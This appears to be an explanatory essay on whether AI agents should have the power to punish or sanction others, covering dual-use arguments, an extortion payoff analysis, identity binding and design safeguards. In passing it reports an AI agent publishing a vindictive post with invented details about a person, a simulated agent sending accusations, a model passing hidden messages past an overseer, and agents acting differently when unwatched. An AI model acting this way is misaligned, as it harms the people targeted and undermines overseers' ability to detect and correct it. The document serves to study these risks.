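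The agents also faced little risk of retaliation. Shambaugh argues that reputation keeps people honest only if others can identify who did something, so it doesn't work on an agent that nobody can trace and anyone can copy. MJ Rathbun argued similarly in its own defence that a boss can discipline or dismiss an employee, while an operator can only add a note to an agent's instructions. This is wrong, because an operator can also switch the agent off. Shambaugh asked for that, and the agent's account on the code-sharing site GitHub then became inactive. But switching it off depended on the cooperation of an operator whom nobody could identify.

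The pharmaceutical company's staff had no chance to defend themselves before the email went out. The simulated Amodei could explain his decision, but his answer didn't change what Atlas did. A report to a regulator at least leaves the penalty to somebody who can investigate and hear the other side, while a warning to investors or a public accusation can do damage before anyone checks whether it's true.

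Shambaugh was unusually well prepared to answer the post publicly. He knew that an AI agent had written it, understood how OpenClaw worked, and had removed much of his personal information from the internet. Someone without that knowledge might have thought an obsessive stranger wrote the post, and would have had a harder time persuading readers that its details were invented.

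## Arguments for and against giving AI agents the power to punish

Any AI agent that can send an email or publish a blog post already has some power to punish, as Shambaugh's experience shows. Researchers disagree about whether to increase that power deliberately by making agents better at sanctioning others and building systems that enforce their sanctions.

### The dual-use argument

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of a course on cooperation among AI systems, calls sanctioning a dual-use capability. Agents can't uphold social norms unless they can impose sanctions. But punishment is also a way of influencing others, and a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, is much more dangerous if it is good at this. The foundation therefore urges great care in advancing such capabilities until developers are confident they can align AI systems.

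This is mainly an argument about timing. The course gives the example that the order in which fast cars and seat belts arrived affected how many people died in traffic. But it notes that the comparison is hard to act on, since few people could have predicted how important seat belts would be before the first car accidents.

Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin made a broader version of the argument in a 2022 Cooperative AI Foundation seminar, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*. An agent that understands others well can also deceive them, and one that can commit to a peaceful agreement can also commit to a threat. Clifton and Martin argued that the foundation should favour skills that robustly improve social welfare over dangerously dual-use ones. They added that this requires a rigorous way to measure the difference, on which they had only early results. A form of sanctioning that reliably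 helped cooperators would still qualify as a skill to favour.

On the other side, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, notes that punishment is often critical for sustaining cooperation. For example, people who sign a contract accept that a court may punish them if they break it, which is partly why they can trust each other. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) predicts that AI systems that are good at cooperating will be better at jointly reining in a misaligned or power-seeking one. That would be a large benefit, but it depends on the cooperative systems being stronger than the dangerous one and identifying it correctly. In Ye and Steinhardt's simplest reporting system, agents removed rule-followers nearly as fast as rule-breakers.

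*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* also suggests that if everyone gets better at coercion, the gains largely cancel out, just as two chess players who train equally hard stay evenly matched, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. This argument is most convincing when coercion only moves wealth from one agent to another. When coercion destroys wealth, the argument depends on each side deterring the other, as nuclear powers do.

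Punishment in the standard game destroys wealth, and equal power to punish did not reliably deter people. The students in the experiment with 71 feuds could all punish each other equally, and on average they finished with less money than they started with. Gains in the ability to coerce also cancel out only if they are widely shared, so the argument is little reassurance if a misaligned agent becomes good at coercion before anyone else does.

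The damage punishment does depends partly on how agents decide when to start and stop. In one proposed framework for learning agents, two agents agree on a measure of their joint welfare and act to maximise it. Each switches to a punishment policy if it detects signs that the other has deviated. The harshest policy, a grim trigger, minimises the other agent's payoff from then on. In theory this sustains cooperation when both agents can see everything, but a single misread action could start a punishment that never ends. More forgiving strategies have done better in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

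The two agents could avoid punishment by handing their decisions to a single agent that maximises one measure. However, they would first have to agree on that measure, and their owners would have to give up control.

### Extortion

An exploiter can use the power to punish without punishing anyone, by demanding payment and threatening those who refuse. Suppose an agent, E, plays at the standard prices, and members can also pay each other directly. E demands 10 tokens from a member who has contributed everything, and threatens to assign that member 10 points if the member refuses.

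| What happens | E's gain or loss | Target's gain or loss | Change in group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target pays | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| The target refuses and E punishes | −10 | −30 | −40 |
| The target refuses and E does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A target who believes the threat loses less by paying. But once the target has refused, E can only lose by punishing, so a sceptical target might not pay. A threat to fine a free rider has the same weakness and destroys the same 40 tokens if it fails. However, a free rider who gives in and contributes 20 tokens makes the group 12 tokens richer, while a target who pays E adds nothing to the group's total.

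Suppose E always carries out its threats. If it demands *d* tokens, spends *c* on punishing each refusal, and a share *p* of its targets pay, extortion is profitable when

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*c* + *d*).

With *c* and *d* both equal to 10, extortion is profitable only if more than half of the targets pay. But E threatens a loss of 30 tokens and so could demand up to 29, in which case just over a quarter would have to pay. If a point removed only 1 token instead of 3, E could demand at most 9, and more than half would have to pay. So the cheap, forceful punishment that sustained contributions in the laboratory also makes extortion easier.

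Reputation helps the extortionist too. If E demands 10 tokens from each of ten agents in turn and punishes the only one that refuses, it still gains 80 tokens. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, acknowledge that an agent could build a reputation for carrying out threats even at a loss to itself. They think this will often be less viable than a cooperative reputation, because the agent has to absorb those losses and also escape punishment for its threats.

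E could also make its threats credible by committing itself to carry them out. AI agents may be unusually good at this, because their developers can write the commitment into software. Hammond and colleagues describe this ability as dual-use as well. For instance, a ransomware victim is more likely to pay if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the data afterwards.

The best defence may be a commitment never to pay. If E knows that a target won't pay, threatening it can only cost E money. Hammond and colleagues compare this to a government's refusal to negotiate with terrorists, which may sacrifice some lives to save more later. But both sides may commit before learning what the other has done. The target then has to refuse, E has to punish, and the group loses 40 tokens that neither side wanted to destroy.

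### Four tests of asymmetric benefit

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* asks whether researchers can identify capabilities that are disproportionately useful for cooperation rather than coercion. For the power to punish, that question can be split into four experimentally testable conditions.

| Condition | What to measure | Requirement in the standard game |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators use the power more than exploiters | How often each type punishes when offered the same targets | A higher rate among cooperators |
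| The power falls mainly on exploiters | How points received change with contributions | More than 0.2 fewer points for each extra token contributed |
| Exploiters can't cheaply answer in kind | The share of points that targets return | Well below two-thirds |
| Earnings rise after costs | Earnings compared with groups that can't punish | More than 6.7 extra tokens contributed for each point assigned |

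A simple count of who punishes would be misleading, because cooperators meet more people who have given less than they have. For a fair comparison, cooperators and free riders need to face the same targets, as in the single-round experiment where free riders punished at least as readily as cooperators. This comparison is easier to run with AI agents than with people, because researchers can train one copy of a model to exploit others and leave another unchanged. Agents might also behave better when they think someone is watching. Hammond and colleagues suggest test scenarios that imply nobody is monitoring the agent, to see whether it then acts against others.

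The share of punishment that falls on exploiters can also be misleading, because free riding can still earn more than contributing when free riders receive most of the punishment. Suppose a free rider receives 3.5 points and a full contributor would receive 1.5, so that 70% of the points fall on the free rider. If everyone else contributes fully, the free rider ends with 33.5 tokens and the contributor with 27.5.

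Retaliation matters because it increases the punisher's losses. If targets return two-thirds of the points they receive, the punisher loses as much per point as the point removes from the target. Punishment failed to sustain contributions at that one-to-one ratio in the Egas and Riedl experiment, and it probably fails at lower rates of retaliation too. Tests should also count indirect retaliation, such as a false report against the punisher.

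The comparison of earnings should separate cooperators from exploiters, because a group's total could rise when exploiters find a better way to collect from everyone else. If the agents' decisions affect customers or other outsiders, the comparison should also include those people's gains and losses.

Successful extortion could go undetected in all of these tests. When every target pays, there are no fines to count, nobody retaliates, and the payments leave the group's total unchanged. Researchers therefore need to record threats and what agents gave up because of them, as well as punishments.

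### How AI agents differ from people

Developers can easily copy an AI agent, but most human institutions rely on the fact that people can't be copied. In a vote like those at Brown University, an operator who ran three of a group's four agents would have enough votes to allow fines for high contributors. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses this kind of abuse, known as a Sybil attack, in which someone creates several fake identities to undermine a network.

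One proposal, identity binding, links an agent or its actions to a legally responsible person or company. A vote could then count operators instead of agents, and an operator couldn't escape a fine by starting a new copy of the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the link private and release it only for legal action. But criminals could steal these identities or use leaked activity records to find agents worth attacking.

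Monitoring is also easier, because software can record everything an agent does on a service, though the record may still miss important behavior. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, passed hidden messages to another model 26% of the time without an equally capable overseer noticing. Companies can monitor only the agents that run on their own systems. Chan and colleagues suggest that those who interact with agents running elsewhere could report incidents.

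People who punish are often angry, which makes their threats credible but can also make their fines excessive. An AI agent doesn't need anger to carry out a threat, but Hammond and colleagues warn that competitive training could select for vengefulness and that models could also learn it from human data. They regard vengefulness as a "crude instrument" for sustaining cooperation and prefer punishments calibrated to avoid unnecessary damage. It is still unclear whether training agents together will lead them to punish unfairness at their own expense, as people do.

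Calibrating punishments could avoid much of the loss seen in the Melbourne feud. Three points instead of 27 would still have cost the target more than it had gained by withholding, and would have destroyed 12 tokens in total instead of 108. An agent that caught only some offences would need to impose a larger fine, but it could calculate how much larger.

Fines may also deter AI agents less than people, since a lost token may mean little to an agent and somebody else usually owns the money. A fine can still work if the operator pays it and changes the agent's instructions, but not if the operator is anonymous or indifferent. A deposit that each agent must post before joining a project would make the loss harder to avoid. When punishing others costs tokens, an agent that doesn't care about spending them also has little reason to punish sparingly.

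### Design options

Designers can restrict the power to punish in several ways, and most of these have costs of their own.

| Option | What it helps prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to deal instead of fining | Losses greater than the target's gains from cooperating | Useless where nobody can exclude the exploiter |
| Limits on targets and fines | Fines for contributors, large extortion demands | Someone must define the offence, and may define it badly |
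| A standard of evidence | Wrongful fines | Some exploiters escape |
| Delegation to an accountable institution | Personal feuds, duplicate fines | A central power that someone could capture |
| Communication before a sanction | Fines for misunderstandings | Delay, and a channel for threats |
| Appeal | Lasting harm from wrongful fines | Time and money for reviews |
| Human approval | Some unjust or runaway sanctions | Slower enforcement, scarce attention |

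Refusing to deal has the strongest built-in protection for cooperators. Suppose the three contributors in the worked example exclude A, the free rider, from the next round, and each token still pays 0.4 to every remaining member. The three still earn 24 tokens each, because A wasn't adding anything to the pot. A earns 20 instead of 44, so it would do better to contribute and earn 32. Excluding A therefore deters free riding without using any of the others' tokens.

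When a group excludes a full contributor, each remaining member loses 8 tokens, whereas they lose nothing by excluding a free rider. The excluded contributor loses 12 tokens, which also limits what an extortionist could demand by threatening to exclude her. But the remaining members lose by excluding a contributor only if they benefit from her contributions. Companies competing for the same customers may gain by excluding an honest rival, as the marketing agents did in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations.

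Several proposals rely on refusing to deal with AI agents that lack certain safeguards or credentials. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn agents not to deal with others that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag insecure websites. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a marketplace where agents must pass an audit and receive a certificate that serves as their professional licence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system in which software refuses any interaction under an invalid credential. But whoever issues the credentials gains a great deal of power. Chan and colleagues warn that a dominant developer could shut out competitors by refusing to recognise their IDs or certificates.

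Limits on targets would let agents fine only those that had broken a stated rule. This protects contributors if the rule is good, but enforcement can sustain a useless rule just as easily. A cap on fines also limits extortion, since no agent would pay more than the maximum fine to avoid one. *Law at the Speed of AI* includes a similar safeguard, a ceiling on permissions that limits the authority any compromised agent can hold.

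Another possibility is to fine only agents that have agreed to the rules in advance. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests that commitments requiring several parties' consent, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation more than commitments an agent can make alone. An extortionist would struggle to get its victims to agree. Free riders could also decline, but the other agents could then refuse to deal with them.

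A standard of evidence can greatly reduce wrongful fines. If three observers each have a 10% chance of mistaking a contributor for a free rider, requiring two of them to agree, rather than letting any one impose a fine, cuts the risk of a wrongful fine from 27% to 2.8%. If observers also miss a real free rider 10% of the time, the chance that one escapes rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, which seems a good tradeoff.

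These figures assume the observers make mistakes independently. Three copies of one model might all misread the same record, and requiring two to agree would then add little protection. *Law at the Speed of AI* addresses this by allowing rules that require the checking model to differ from the agent's, and by requiring separately administered approvals. Reports can also be dishonest. Chan and colleagues expect agents to become better at writing convincing false reports, which attackers could use to distract regulators from real incidents. They suggest linking reports to a legal identity could help.

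*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested delegation to an institution in an experiment where the offence was cooperation between firms. Pairs of language models ran competing firms in a simulated market. The firms could collude by dividing the products between them, so that each faced less competition and customers lost out. The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each: no rules against collusion, a written ban added to the prompts, and an added institution with public rules and sanctions.

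In the last condition, a program turned market results into cases backed by evidence. Another program could impose only the sanctions listed in the public rules, and it recorded every step in a permanent log. The rules gave offenders a way to return to good standing. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs without rules to 5.6% of runs under this institution. The written ban brought no reliable improvement.

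This is good evidence that enforceable consequences can restrain language models when instructions don't. It doesn't show that an institution works better than peer punishment, because the firms couldn't fine each other. The programs also applied rules that the researchers had written, so the experiment didn't test what happens if somebody corrupts the enforcer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for institutions that encourage trustworthy interactions between self-interested agents, but notes that infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour is still less mature.

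An early sanctioning system could also be hard to replace. Chan and colleagues give the example of the protocol that directs internet traffic, which lets any network claim to have a route to another. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally brought the site down worldwide. A more secure version of the protocol exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it. Agents that came to depend on a flawed sanctioning system might be similarly slow to leave it.

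Communication before a sanction lets the target explain or correct a mistake. In the large online experiment, chat was the best predictor of success with punishment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests that ordinary messages probably favour cooperation because an agent can ignore a channel that isn't useful. That reasoning is weaker when the sender can punish, because an agent that ignores E's demand still loses 30 tokens if E carries out the threat. Designers could require every warning to cite a shared rule and treat any demand for a private payment as an offence.

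Appeals work best when a sanction can be reversed. Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions, much as banks reverse fraudulent payments. In the standard game, fined tokens disappear, so an agent that won an appeal could not recover them. A third party could instead hold the tokens until the deadline for appeals had passed, so that an innocent agent could get them back. But a rollback can't make readers forget a false accusation. Chan and colleagues also warn that easy rollbacks could make developers and users less careful, and suggest charging for them through insurance premiums or deductibles.

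Requiring human approval could stop an unjust sanction before it does harm, and a record of who approved it would make someone accountable. But Chan and colleagues note that reviewers may ignore warnings that are too frequent or complicated, and may trust automated systems without checking them. Hammond and colleagues describe how a US missile defence system identified a British plane as a target during the Iraq War in 2003. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it, and both people on the plane died.

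Agents could also start and escalate a feud before anyone had time to read the first request. Financial exchanges, where algorithms also act faster than people, can halt trading, as they did during the 2010 crash, when US stocks lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. A similar pause between punishment stages would give reviewers time to intervene, but would also leave an exploiter unpunished for longer.

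Threats are also less credible when a human can intervene. This weakens an extortionist, whose owner might refuse to approve a punishment that also harms the owner, but it also weakens an agent trying to deter free riders. Hammond and colleagues point out that people who want their threats to be believed have a reason to remove themselves from the decision. For example, during the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders could no longer order one.
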